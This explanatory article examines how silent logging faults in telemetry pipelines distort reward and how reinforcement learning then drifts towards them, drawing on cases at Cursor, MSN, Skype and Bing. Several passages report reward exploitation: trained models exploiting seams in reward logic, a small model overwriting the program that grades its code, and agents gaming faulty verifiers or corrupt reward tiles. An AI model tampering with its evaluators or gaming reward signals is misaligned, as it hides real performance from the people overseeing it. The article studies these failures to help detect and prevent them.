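# How ordinary logging errors become reward that a trained system exploits

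## How a logged outcome becomes a reward

Many software systems now learn from records of what happened after they acted. A news site's recommender learns from clicks, a shopping assistant from purchases, and a coding assistant from the edits that programmers keep. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm assigns each action a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. In the systems discussed here, a program computes the reward from logs, which are the files and tables where other programs record what users did.

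A logging fault is an unintended error in how software records, moves, joins or counts outcomes. For example, a phone loses its connection before sending a message, a server receives the same message twice, or two teams count "completed tasks" by different rules. A fault is silent if it causes no crash and sets off no alarm. When the numbers only go into a monthly report, a silent fault usually just misleads readers. When a training algorithm uses the same numbers as reward, the fault changes what the system does next, and the changed system produces the next batch of logs. If the error credits some behaviour, training makes that behaviour more common, even though nothing in the system aims to tamper with the record.

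Companies run this kind of training at very different speeds. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Meta trains its bidding policy offline on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are costly. The shopping agents in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) learn from real sessions that ended in a purchase, with the reward based on the item bought. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the use of user feedback for coding agents as still largely passive, with developers extracting it from old interaction logs for the next round of training. The code editor Cursor is an exception, going from user feedback to an updated model within hours.

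An event is one record that software writes when something happens, such as a click or a finished task. The true outcome is what happened to the user or the task, whether or not any event describes it correctly. The measured reward is the number that a program computes from the events, and training uses only that number. Training changes the policy, which is the rule or model that chooses actions.

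### From a kept edit to a training step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test. The assistant rewrites a function, and the programmer reads the change, judges it good and keeps it. A record of this true outcome passes through several programs before it affects the model, and any of them can introduce an error into the record while running normally.

First, the policy on a server picks one of many possible responses, and the server records the decision with an identifier. This record can already be wrong, because other software may replace the response after the policy has chosen it. At MSN, Microsoft's news portal, editors sometimes locked a story into place. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) points out that typical systems then record only the editors' choice, so the learning algorithm processes it as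 if the policy had made it.

The client, the program on the user's machine, then needs a rule for turning the user's behaviour into an event. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives one for code completion in Continue, an open-source coding tool. The plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass without Tab or the user makes some other edit. It therefore reports a rejection when a programmer studies a long suggestion for twelve seconds, even if they like it.

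Clients commonly store events locally and upload them in batches. If the programmer shuts the laptop before an upload and the client clears its queue on restart, any events still in the queue are lost, and the server has no record of them. Telemetry loss is the share of events that never reach the data used for analysis or training.

Uploads also fail halfway. A client that gets no confirmation sends the event again, so the server needs deduplication, the removal of repeated copies of the same event. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a design that uses an idempotence key, an identifier that stays the same across copies of one piece of feedback. If the key already exists, the software skips the learning update. This protection fails if the client generates a new identifier for each attempt, because the software then counts every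 retry as new feedback from a satisfied user.

The server then joins the event to the record of the decision, usually through a shared identifier. Engineers also set an attribution window, the period after a decision in which an outcome still counts towards it. If a new version of the client writes the identifier in a different format, the event arrives intact but matches no decision. In the design that Agarwal and colleagues describe, a decision without feedback at the end of a fixed waiting period gets a default reward, such as 0, so a failed join and a user who did not respond produce the same entry.

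Another program computes the metric. "Edit kept" might mean that the new code is still there after an hour, after a day, or when the programmer next commits. If the program compares the text exactly and an automatic formatter re-indents the file in the meantime, the program counts good edits as discarded.

The remaining records go to the training step, often after a filter removes malformed ones. The filter can also remove failures. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one of two exploits they found in Cursor's coding model began with such a filter.

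The overridden action and the filter come from practice. The other faults in this walk-through could arise from how such pipelines work, but they are not reported incidents.

### Two paths and a logged tuple

The join is needed because the decision and its outcome reach the log by different routes. At MSN, front-end servers chose the articles using a local copy of the model, which took about 0.2 milliseconds per decision in a test. Clicks came back from readers' browsers through a separate web interface. The server has everything it needs for the decision when the request arrives, but the outcome happens seconds or days later on someone else's machine, and a separate subsystem often collects it. Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of distributed collection a common source of data errors.

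Their remedy was the Decision Service, a general-purpose system that Microsoft built for such problems. MSN made it the default for logged-in readers in early 2016. The system is old now, but its design still shows what a learning system needs from its logs. Its four components form a loop. The first explores by choosing actions partly at random, the second logs each decision and later joins the reward to it, the third learns a new model from the joined data, and the fourth deploys that model. In a two-week experiment on a prominent segment of the MSN homepage, the service raised the click-through rate by more than 25% over the editors' ordering.

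Each interaction is logged as a tuple (x, a, r, p). The context x is the information available to the policy, such as the reader's location and browsing history. The action a is the article shown, the reward r is 1 if the reader clicked it and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability with which the policy chose that action. The service records x, a and p under a key when the policy chooses the article, and the reward arrives later under the same key.

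The last entry looks like bookkeeping, but much depends on it. A policy that always shows its current favourite produces no evidence about the alternatives, so MSN's policy picked an article at random 33% of the time. With p on record, engineers can use the same log to estimate how some other policy π would have performed:

value of π ≈ (1/N) · Σ r/p, where N is the number of logged interactions and the sum runs over those in which π would have chosen the logged action.

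Dividing each click by p, the probability that the article was shown, corrects for some articles being shown less often than others. With ten candidate articles at MSN's setting, the favourite appears with probability 0.703 and each of the others with probability 0.033. A click on the favourite therefore counts as about 1.4 clicks, and a click on any other article counts as about 30. This weighting removes the bias if the log is correct, but if a fault adds a false click to a rarely shown article, that click also counts as about 30.

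The method's estimates are unbiased in theory, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the theory "simply assumes correct data is provided as input", which they say is hard to ensure in practice. To measure the effect of two errors they had encountered in real deployments, they deliberately corrupted a day of MSN data. They trained a policy on 80% of the day's data, tested it on the remaining 20%, and compared its estimated performance on the two parts. With correct data, the estimates agreed to within 5%. When they overrode a tenth of the logged actions, as an editor might, and left the logged probabilities unchanged, the estimates differed by a factor of 3.0. When they included the identity of the chosen action in the input features, the estimates differed by a factor of 8.7.

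The experiment measured biases in an estimate. It did not follow a policy over many rounds to see whether it drifted towards the error, so it does not show an exploit. According to a footnote in the same paper, failures of this kind typically go unpublished, which probably partly explains why the public evidence is so uneven.

### What the training step does with the number

Cursor's other model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p now stands for the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which comes to p − 0.25. The model therefore gains by making a suggestion whenever the chance exceeds 25%,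 and by staying silent otherwise. (The production reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.)

The algorithm that gets it there is a policy gradient method. It lets the policy act with some randomness, and then changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where J is the average reward, s the situation (here, the state of the user's code), a the action, and π(a | s, θ) the probability that the policy takes that action in that situation. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction that makes the action more probable. R, the measured reward, sets how far to go and with which sign. Whatever the user thought of the suggestion enters the calculation through R or not at all.

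Most methods compare R with a baseline, a reference level of reward, before using it. A reward of 0.6 is high for a task where the usual reward is 0.2, but low for one where it is 0.9. The advantage is an action's measured reward minus the baseline. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common method for training in simulated coding environments. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts within the group. If one attempt out of four succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the baseline is their average, 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while the others each have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely.

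Some versions of this method also divide the advantages by their standard deviation within the group. Cursor decided against it because, in a group where every attempt is equally correct, the division magnifies small differences in behaviour. Suppose four attempts all succeed, but one receives a reward of 1.01 instead of 1.00 for some irrelevant reason. After the division its advantage is 1.73, the same as the single success in the group above would get after the same division. A logging fault worth a hundredth of a point would then affect the update as much as the difference between solving the task and failing it. This example is hypothetical, and the report mentions no such fault.

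### A loop that closes in five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how they train it on live use. Code in the client turns user interactions into signals, and data pipelines on the server carry the signals to the training system. Each cycle converts billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from these interactions into rewards, which the training system uses to update the model's weights. The engineers then run the updated model through test suites to check for regressions, and deploy it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours.

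Cursor ships new versions quickly because the gradient formula holds only for actions sampled from the policy being trained. Each update changes the policy, so Cursor needs fresh data from the new version before updating it again. For Tab, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. They found that with the improved Composer 1.5, agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The edit and follow-up figures, like the reward, come from logged user behaviour, so a fault in logging that both share would distort the test as well as the training.

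Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit every seam in the stack, from data collection to the reward logic. They also see live training as a safeguard, because real users want to get work done and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, so each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report. The argument has some merit, and they did catch both of their cases. But the safeguard works only if somebody learns that users are unhappy, and that information usually comes from the same events that a logging fault drops or miscounts.

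Suppose that, under Tab's simplified reward, the pipeline loses one acceptance in five and logs it as a rejection. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance truly earns 0.05 on average, so it should be shown. But its logged acceptance rate is 24%, which makes its measured reward −0.01, and training suppresses it. The error has raised the threshold for showing a suggestion from 25% to just over 31%. On a dashboard, the retrained model would make fewer suggestions and have a higher acceptance rate. Jain reports both changes for the new Tab model, with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Nothing indicates that a fault contributed to them, but it would be impossible to tell from those two figures alone.

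In this example, only the component that lost the events failed. The optimizer worked as designed. The gradient was correct for the logged numbers, even though those numbers were wrong, and the model improved on the only measure available.

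## Why training finds an error that the system knows nothing about

In the Tab example, a fault in the log led training to suppress good suggestions. Many other faults would have done no such harm. To see what makes the difference, write the measured reward as a sum,

R = R* + e,

where R* is the reward that a correct log would have produced and e is the error. If the log gives an action too much credit, e is positive. If it gives too little, e is negative.

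The policy gradient averages the product of R and ∇ log π, the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. Putting in the sum splits this into two averages:

E[∇ log π · R] = E[∇ log π · R*] + E[∇ log π · e].

The average with R* is the gradient that training would follow with a correct log. The average with e simplifies, because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Making one action more probable makes others less probable, so over the policy's own choices ∇ log π averages to zero:

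Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

When one of two quantities averages to zero, the average of their product is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Therefore

gradient from the log = true gradient + Cov(e, ∇ log π),

where the covariance runs over the actions within each situation, and the gradient averages it over situations. An error changes the expected direction of training only if it differs between actions that the policy could have taken in the same situation.

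Suppose a bug adds 0.1 to the reward of every action in Python files. The error is then constant within each situation, and covariance with a constant is zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the same argument for baselines, which leave the expected gradient unchanged if they depend on the situation but not on the action. The bug acts as an accidental baseline. It may make individual updates noisier, but it does not change the average update, however large the error is.

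Tab can also stay silent, which produces no event and earns 0, so a bug that adds 0.1 to the reward for every suggestion shown does not affect all actions equally. Under the simplified reward, it lowers the threshold for showing a suggestion from a 25% chance of acceptance to 15%.

The same covariance appears in research on verifiers, the programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong and so supply the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct the gradient for a verifier's known error rates. Their correction assumes that, among equally correct answers, the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to which answer the model wrote. If this assumption fails, a covariance term remains. They suggest treating it as a warning sign when superficial features under the model's control, such as style, predict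 the verifier's decisions.

### A five-point error in favour of the worse action

Suppose an assistant has two ways of handling a request. Method A actually succeeds 60% of the time and method B 57%. A logging error adds 5 percentage points to B's recorded success rate, so the log shows 62% for B and the correct 60% for A. At the start of training, the assistant uses B for 10% of requests.

One simple training rule shifts the log-odds of B (the logarithm of B's probability divided by A's) by the step size times the difference in measured reward. With a step size of 1 and a reward difference of 0.02, each update adds 0.02 to the log-odds. Raising B's probability from 10% to 90% moves the log-odds from −2.2 to +2.2, which takes about 220 updates.

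| Updates | Share of B | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| 110 | 50% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| 220 | 90% | 61.8% | 57.3% |

Anyone following the measured numbers would see a small, steady improvement. True success falls by 2.4 points over the same period.

Real updates are noisy, but even a gap this small can shift the policy, because the bias adds up over many updates while the noise mostly averages out. With 100 sessions of each method per update, a single estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, more than three times the gap. After 220 updates, the log-odds would still have moved 4.4 toward B, give or take 1. The policy would drift to B even though no single batch would contain enough evidence for an analyst to notice a difference between A and B.

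Training comes to favour B only if the fault is larger than A's true lead. If the fault added only 2 points to B, the log would show 59% for B and 60% for A, and training would still favour A, though it would need three times as many updates as with a correct log. A fault is therefore most likely to mislead training when the methods are nearly equal in quality. Once a system has discarded its bad options, it may be choosing mostly among such methods, and small faults would then matter more than they did early in its development.

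How quickly B grows also depends on how often the policy already uses it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one parameter sets the log-odds, the expected step of an ordinary policy gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of one of the two actions. The step is small when either action is rare because a rarely taken action provides little evidence. Under that rule, B takes about 1,330 updates to go from 10% to 90%, instead of 220. If B starts at 0.1%, it needs about 50,000 updates to reach 10%. If it starts at exactly zero, it never grows, because training can only reinforce actions the policy sometimes takes.

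### Random errors and the J formula

Some errors depend on the action and still do little harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, for a given true outcome, it does not depend on the task or the model's output, and systematic if it does. Two numbers are enough to describe random errors: the false-positive rate, the chance that a failure is logged as a success, and the false-negative rate, the chance that a success is logged as a failure.

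A true success earns a measured 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a true failure earns it with probability FPR. As Cai and colleagues prove, this gives

expected measured reward = FPR + J · true reward, with J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

The false-positive rate is the same for every action, so it cancels, leaving the true reward multiplied by J. The covariance gives the same result. The error does vary between actions, because a method that succeeds more often has more successes that can be recorded as failures. But it varies in proportion to true success, so the covariance is (J − 1) times the true gradient. Adding this to the true gradient gives J times the true gradient.

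With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. Methods A and B would have measured rates of 52% and 49.9%, so the measured gap is 2.1 points instead of the true 3. Training still favors A, but A takes about 209 updates instead of 146 to go from 10% to 90% of choices.

The direction reverses only if J is negative, meaning that the log records true failures as successes at a higher rate than true successes. Carelessness alone rarely causes this, but mixed-up codes could. If a new client release swaps the values for "accepted" and "rejected", J is −1, and training pushes the system in the wrong direction as strongly as an accurate log would push it in the right one. If J is 0, the record is unrelated to the truth, so the system can't learn anything from it.

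Rad and colleagues extend this to the method that compares several attempts at the same task and divides by their standard deviation. They find the same boundary at J = 0 and conclude that, for positive J, noise affects how fast the system learns but not where it ends up. The slowdown can be considerable. The share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time when there are no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to training time when there are. Real training also stops at some point, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that random errors do lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

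The formula depends on both rates being the same for all actions. If the log loses one in twenty of A's successes and none of B's, A's measured rate drops to 57% and the two methods tie. If it loses one in ten, A's measured rate drops to 54% and training moves to B, even if the log never credits B with a false success.

Not every systematic error is exploitable. Gupta and Joshi use the word only for false positives whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested programming tasks whose incomplete test suites let some wrong programs pass. It found that training did not amplify these false positives, although close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. The two-action example shows the direction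 in which training will push, but it is a poor guide to how fast a large language model will move that way.

### Errors tied to a situation

In tasks with many steps, unlike the cases so far, the policy's early actions influence which situations it faces later. An error that cancels out within a situation can then still reward the actions that lead to it. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), multiplies the gradient for each action by the sum of the rewards that follow, with distant rewards counting for less, so any error in those rewards is credited to the earlier action.

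Suppose a travel assistant can complete a booking in the chat or send a link that opens the company's app. Half of the people served in the chat get the right booking, compared with 40% of those who follow the link. A logging error in the current version of the app adds 0.2 to the reward of every session. Because the assistant gets this extra reward whatever it does in the app, the error doesn't affect which actions training favors there. But it does affect the choice between the chat and the link. The chat earns an average of 0.5 and the link earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so training teaches the assistant to send people to the app. An error that inflates rewards during one hour of the day would work the same way if the agent could postpone tasks into that hour.

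Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, observed this kind of steering in a small simulated grid, where an agent could move from tile to tile or stay put. Up to four good tiles gave a true reward of 0.9 per step, and empty tiles gave 0.1. On one faulty tile, the agent received a reward of 1 although the true reward was 0. They trained the agent with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, in 100 runs of a million steps each. With four good tiles available, the agent still spent almost all its time on the faulty tile, so its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.01.

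### What a learner cannot tell from its rewards

The grid illustrates a general model in the same paper. The model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a task with many steps, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which turns the true reward in a state into the observed one. This function leaves the reward unchanged on tiles with working sensors but returns 1 on the faulty tile, whatever the true reward is. The agent receives only the observed reward, while the researchers judge it by the true one.

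The corruption function does not represent what caused the corruption. The paper's examples include a boat-racing game with a badly chosen score, a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. All three take the same mathematical form, and Everitt and colleagues write that in the standard model "the source of the corruption is unimportant". The learner cannot distinguish a dropped event from deliberate tampering if both change the reward in the same way.

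Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy for the same world. It assumes finitely many states, rewards evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and no restrictions on the true rewards or the corruption. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy that earns a true total of G over t steps in one world earns t − G in the other, so it cannot do well in both, and its observations don't reveal which one it is in. Similarly, method B's 62% may be a real 62% or a 57% with 5 points added, and the success counts are the same either way.

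Engineers usually know more than this. They may know that payments are recorded reliably, or that a fault affects only a few screens. Everitt and colleagues therefore also study an easier case, in which only a few states can be corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They construct worlds of this kind in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent still does almost as badly as possible. So does an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it, because it has no data on which states are corrupt.

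The system lacks a second observation of the same outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence that the reward is inflated. The paper proves that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from a state known to be uncorrupted, or from more than 2q different states when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority of the observations are correct. For logs, the equivalent would be a separate record of the same outcome that does not pass through the same code. The proofs assume that the corruption stays fixed, whereas logging faults appear and disappear with software releases.

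### Picking the best of many

A faulty metric can have this effect without any learning. Teams often choose between finished alternatives, such as prompts, versions of a model, or answers sampled from one model. Someone who compared methods A and B over enough sessions and kept the one with the higher logged success would pick B in a single step.

Even if the model doesn't change, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set makes a faulty answer more likely. Suppose 2% of the model's answers happen to trigger a scoring error that ranks them above every sound answer. If the system delivers the first answer it generates, it delivers a faulty one 2% of the time. If it generates ten and delivers the one with the highest score, that rises to 18%, and with a hundred, to 87%.

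A verifier that only accepts or rejects limits selection in another way. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a test suite passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 correct and 45 wrong ones pass, so two-thirds of accepted answers are correct. Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change that proportion. A stricter verifier can do better if it reduces false positives by a larger proportion than correct acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the achievable accuracy depends on how a verifier performs when it lets through almost no false positives, which tests that use little compute cannot predict.

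Everitt and colleagues examine a defence called quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from all options above some reward threshold instead of always taking the top one. In the example with a hundred answers, choosing at random from the best twenty would deliver a faulty answer about 10% of the time and a somewhat weaker answer the rest of the time. In the grid with four good tiles, quantilising agents earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning. With a single good tile, they earned only 0.05 to 0.38. The defence works only when sound options outnumber faulty ones near the top.

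### Whether the system has to know about the fault

The policy in the two-action example is a single number, which cannot represent a belief about logs, yet it ends up exploiting the fault. The agent in the grid received its own coordinates and the observed reward, but no information about sensors or how they fail. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness become more common without anyone planning it. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an older essay on reinforcement learning, points out that anything left out of the reward has a weight of zero. Any difference between the log and what happened is left out of the reward, so it has zero weight too.

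Selection on measured reward is therefore enough to produce an exploit, but something else may also have been involved in a particular case, especially when the learner is a large language model. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about software, and its task may include the code that records outcomes. It could correctly identify a fault and choose its actions accordingly. If those actions received more reward, training would reinforce the reasoning along with them.

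Fixing the log has different effects under the two explanations. If B is only a habit, the fix removes B's advantage and further training makes B less frequent. In the example, B would fall from 90% back to 10% in about 146 updates. If the model looks for faults in its reward, it may drop B and exploit another fault.

A sudden jump in a behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, and so is a policy that chooses B only in the faulty version of an app. With the ordinary policy gradient, B took 50,000 updates to climb from 0.1% to 10% and only 1,330 more to become the dominant choice, which would look like a moment of insight on a chart. The covariance also acts separately in each situation, so selection can confine B to the faulty version as long as the version number is among the policy's inputs.

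A better test is to change the fault without retraining the model. Researchers could correct the log, or move the extra credit to method A, then tell the trained model about the change and watch its next choices before any further training. A model that chose B out of habit should keep choosing it, while one that chose B because it knew about the fault should switch at once. Researchers would also need a comparison in which the model is told about an irrelevant change, since language models tend to adjust to whatever a prompt emphasises. A model that did not believe the message would also keep choosing B, so the test could mistake disbelief for habit.

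If a model writes in its reasoning that failed requests never reach the log and then makes a request fail, it has clearly represented the fault. Not mentioning the fault is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't represented it, because a model does not write down everything that influences its output.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu in which a small language model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. A direction in the model's internal activations, associated with taking shortcuts, tracked the cheating as it developed during training. Suppressing that direction while the model generated answers reduced cheating from 99.9% of attempts to 72.3%, so the direction contributed to the cheating, but most of it continued without that direction. The case also involved outright tampering, and a general tendency to take shortcuts is not the same as knowing about a particular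 fault.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that training finds such errors through selection. They trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its arithmetic collapsed. A model that had understood the rule could have added the word to its usual calculation and still answered correctly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the verifier rewarded right and wrong answers equally, so even a model that knew the rule would have had no incentive to stay correct.

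Developers often write that a model "figured out" a loophole. Cursor's engineers use this kind of language about Composer, and Everitt and colleagues write that the boat-racing agent "found a way" to score highly by circling in a lagoon. When the writers have access to the training data, this shorthand is decent evidence that a behaviour became more common, that it earned measured reward without the intended result, and that someone traced the connection. It does not establish that the model represented the fault, or that it would look for another one after a repair. To show either, the developers would have to report a test of the model itself, such as the changed-log test, because the training curve could look the same either way.

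## Outcomes that are never recorded

Missing events are the best-documented kind of logging fault, mainly because companies that run A/B tests have had to explain results that made no sense. In *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss*, Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues (2019) traced such losses at Microsoft, mostly in Skype.

In Skype, one component reports whether a call connected, others report on sound and picture quality, and the interface reports the user's rating, which Skype requests after a random selection of calls. Each component typically writes one event per call to a cache on the device, and an uploader sends the cached events to Microsoft when conditions allow.

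The app's events often fail to reach Microsoft. Some callers have only a metered 2G connection, and the uploader limits its activity during calls to leave bandwidth for the conversation. If the user or the operating system closes the app in the background, events not yet saved to disk are lost. A cheap phone may have so little storage for the cache that the queue fills up and the app drops events. The uploader sends important business measures such as ratings first and resends them if necessary, so technical measures go last and may never leave the phone. Even an event that reaches Microsoft is lost from the joined data if a bug has garbled its call or device identifier, because the join then fails.

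Weak networks, cheap phones and crashes cause bad calls as well as lost records. Gupchup and colleagues found that most of Skype's lost records were associated with poor experiences, so the surviving records make the service look better than it is.

A record can also go to the wrong place. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) describes a Microsoft test that sent the two groups of users to different websites. The control group's site redirected visitors from outside the United States to an international site, which logged to another system, so those visitors were missing from the control group's data.

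### When the losses favour one version

Skype once tested a new design for the survey in which users rate their calls. Ratings rose by 8%, which surprised the team. The new version had a bug that stopped it from submitting poor ratings, and its telemetry loss differed from the old version's by 13%. After the team fixed the bug and repeated the test, the two designs showed no statistical difference.

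In a test of the note-taking app OneNote, new users saw either three introductory screens or one. The three-screen version failed to log sessions in which the user gave up during the introduction. Its recorded users therefore looked more engaged, and the one-screen version seemed to reduce engagement among new users. The one-screen group had about 4% more recorded new users than the other, although the test was designed to split new users evenly, and this sample ratio mismatch pointed to the error. The mismatch did not appear in the data for all users, where the one-screen version seemed to increase engagement. After the logging was fixed, the one-screen version made no difference to engagement in either population.

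Both of these losses came from bugs, but a version can also change the loss rate while working as designed. Skype tested four settings meant to improve video on slow connections. Settings with a lower bandwidth threshold exposed calls to harder conditions, which also caused more telemetry to be lost. The loss rates of the best and worst versions differed by only 0.7%, but the result was worthless because the team could not separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the missing calls.

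These biases were measured in comparisons between fixed versions, and no learner exploited them. But anyone who chose the version with the higher recorded ratings would have chosen the survey that lost the bad ratings, and a training algorithm choosing between survey designs would have done the same for the same reason.

### A formula for what the survivors leave out

Gupchup and colleagues describe the damage with a small statistical model. Let T be 1 for sessions with the new version and 0 for the others, and let L be 1 if the session's record is lost. The outcome Y is then

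Y = β₀ + β_T · T + β_L · L + β_int · T · L + noise.

Here β_L is the difference between lost and recorded sessions under the old version, and β_int is how much the new version's effect in lost sessions differs from its effect in recorded ones. Every surviving record has L = 0, so comparing the survivors gives β_T. A comparison of all sessions would give β_T plus

β_L · (loss rate of new version − loss rate of old version) + β_int · (loss rate of new version).

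The term with β_L, which the paper calls correlation bias, appears when the two versions lose records at different rates, as in the bandwidth test. The term with β_int, or interaction bias, can appear even when the rates are equal, if the new version works differently in the sessions that go missing than in the recorded ones.

In Skype's test of a new video decoder, both groups lost more than 10% of their video records. The surviving records showed almost no change. For example, the total time the picture was frozen fell by 0.03%. Gupchup and colleagues calculated what the complete data would have shown under different assumptions about the calls with missing records. If the decoder had helped those calls, freezing would have fallen by 2.47%, and if it had harmed them, freezing would have risen by 2.43%. The test had about 30 million observations in each group, but adding more surviving records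 would not show how the decoder affected the missing calls.

Interaction bias is hard to notice, whereas unequal loss is fairly easy to notice but usually impossible to undo. The standard statistical remedy is to give extra weight to surviving records that resemble the lost ones. This often failed for Skype, because good estimates of network quality are scarce when the network is bad, and a crash that destroys every record of its kind leaves nothing to reweight. A 5% loss would rarely reverse a decision as long as both versions lost records at the same rate, so the team settled for a target of 5%, with no significant difference between the two rates.

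A learning system can easily violate that condition, because its own choices affect which records survive. Suppose methods A and B again have true success rates of 60% and 57%. This time the log adds no credit to B but loses 20% of the records of B's failures. Out of 1,000 sessions with B, 570 successes and 344 of the 430 failures reach the log. B's recorded success rate is therefore 570/914, or 62.4%, so training shifts the system towards B.

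The formula recovers the truth if someone knows what is missing. B has a recorded lead of 2.4 points. The missing sessions are 8.6% of B's total and all failed, so their success rate is 62.4 points below that of the recorded ones. Multiplying the two gives a correction of −5.4 points, which turns the lead into B's true deficit of 3 points. (A loses nothing, so only the sum of β_L and β_int matters here.)

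A much smaller loss would produce a tie. If only 50 of B's failures disappear, its recorded rate is 570/950, or 60%. Those 50 failures are 5% of B's sessions, a loss that would have been within Skype's target if A had lost the same percentage.

### Clicks that had more time to arrive

At Bing, the missing records were successes. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which Bing ran extra JavaScript whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code made Bing slightly slower because it updated a cookie before the browser could open the page, but recorded clicks still went up.

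Like most sites at the time, Bing counted clicks with a beacon, a request for a one-pixel image that the browser sends to the server as the user leaves. Chrome, Firefox and Safari cancelled many of these requests when the next page started to load, and in Safari the losses sometimes exceeded 50%. The extra code held the user on the old page a little longer, so more beacons arrived. Kohavi and colleagues had seen added delay produce an artificial improvement in several experiments.

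Two other changes had the same effect. When the MSN homepage began to open the email service Hotmail in a new tab, recorded clicks on the Hotmail link rose. Most of the increase was artificial, because the old page stayed open and gave the beacon time to arrive. The exception was Internet Explorer, which finished such requests even after the user had left the page. When Bing began to show related searches by updating the page in place, recorded clicks on them rose by more than the total number of searches could explain.

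People made these changes, and none of the three cases involved a learner. But a policy could well control how a link opens. Suppose that 10% of readers click a link either way, and the site loses half of the beacons when the link opens in the same tab and none when it opens in a new one. The site would record click rates of 5% and 10%, so training would soon lead the policy to open everything in new tabs, whatever readers thought of it. A policy that controlled the delay after a click would learn to make people wait. Kohavi and colleagues cite research at Amazon, Google and Microsoft which found that delays of a few hundred milliseconds severely damage revenue and user experience.

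### Dropping a missing outcome or counting it as a failure

The Skype survey and the Bing test also treated missing records differently. Skype averaged only the ratings that arrived, so a missing rating was left out of the average. In a click log, a lost click looks the same as no click, so it counts as a failure, as it does under the Decision Service's default reward of 0.

Neither rule is right in general. The table shows how each one changes method B's recorded success rate, which should be 57%. Method A's recorded rate stays at 60%, which is correct.

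| What the log loses | B's rate if missing outcomes are dropped | B's rate if they count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of B's failures | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| 20% of all B's sessions, at random | 57.0% | 45.6% |
| 20% of B's successes | 51.5% | 45.6% |

Dropping records with missing outcomes is correct if the chance of losing a record doesn't depend on the outcome, while counting them as failures is correct if only failures go missing. When successes go missing, both rules make B look worse than it is, and counting the missing outcomes as failures underrates B more than dropping them does.

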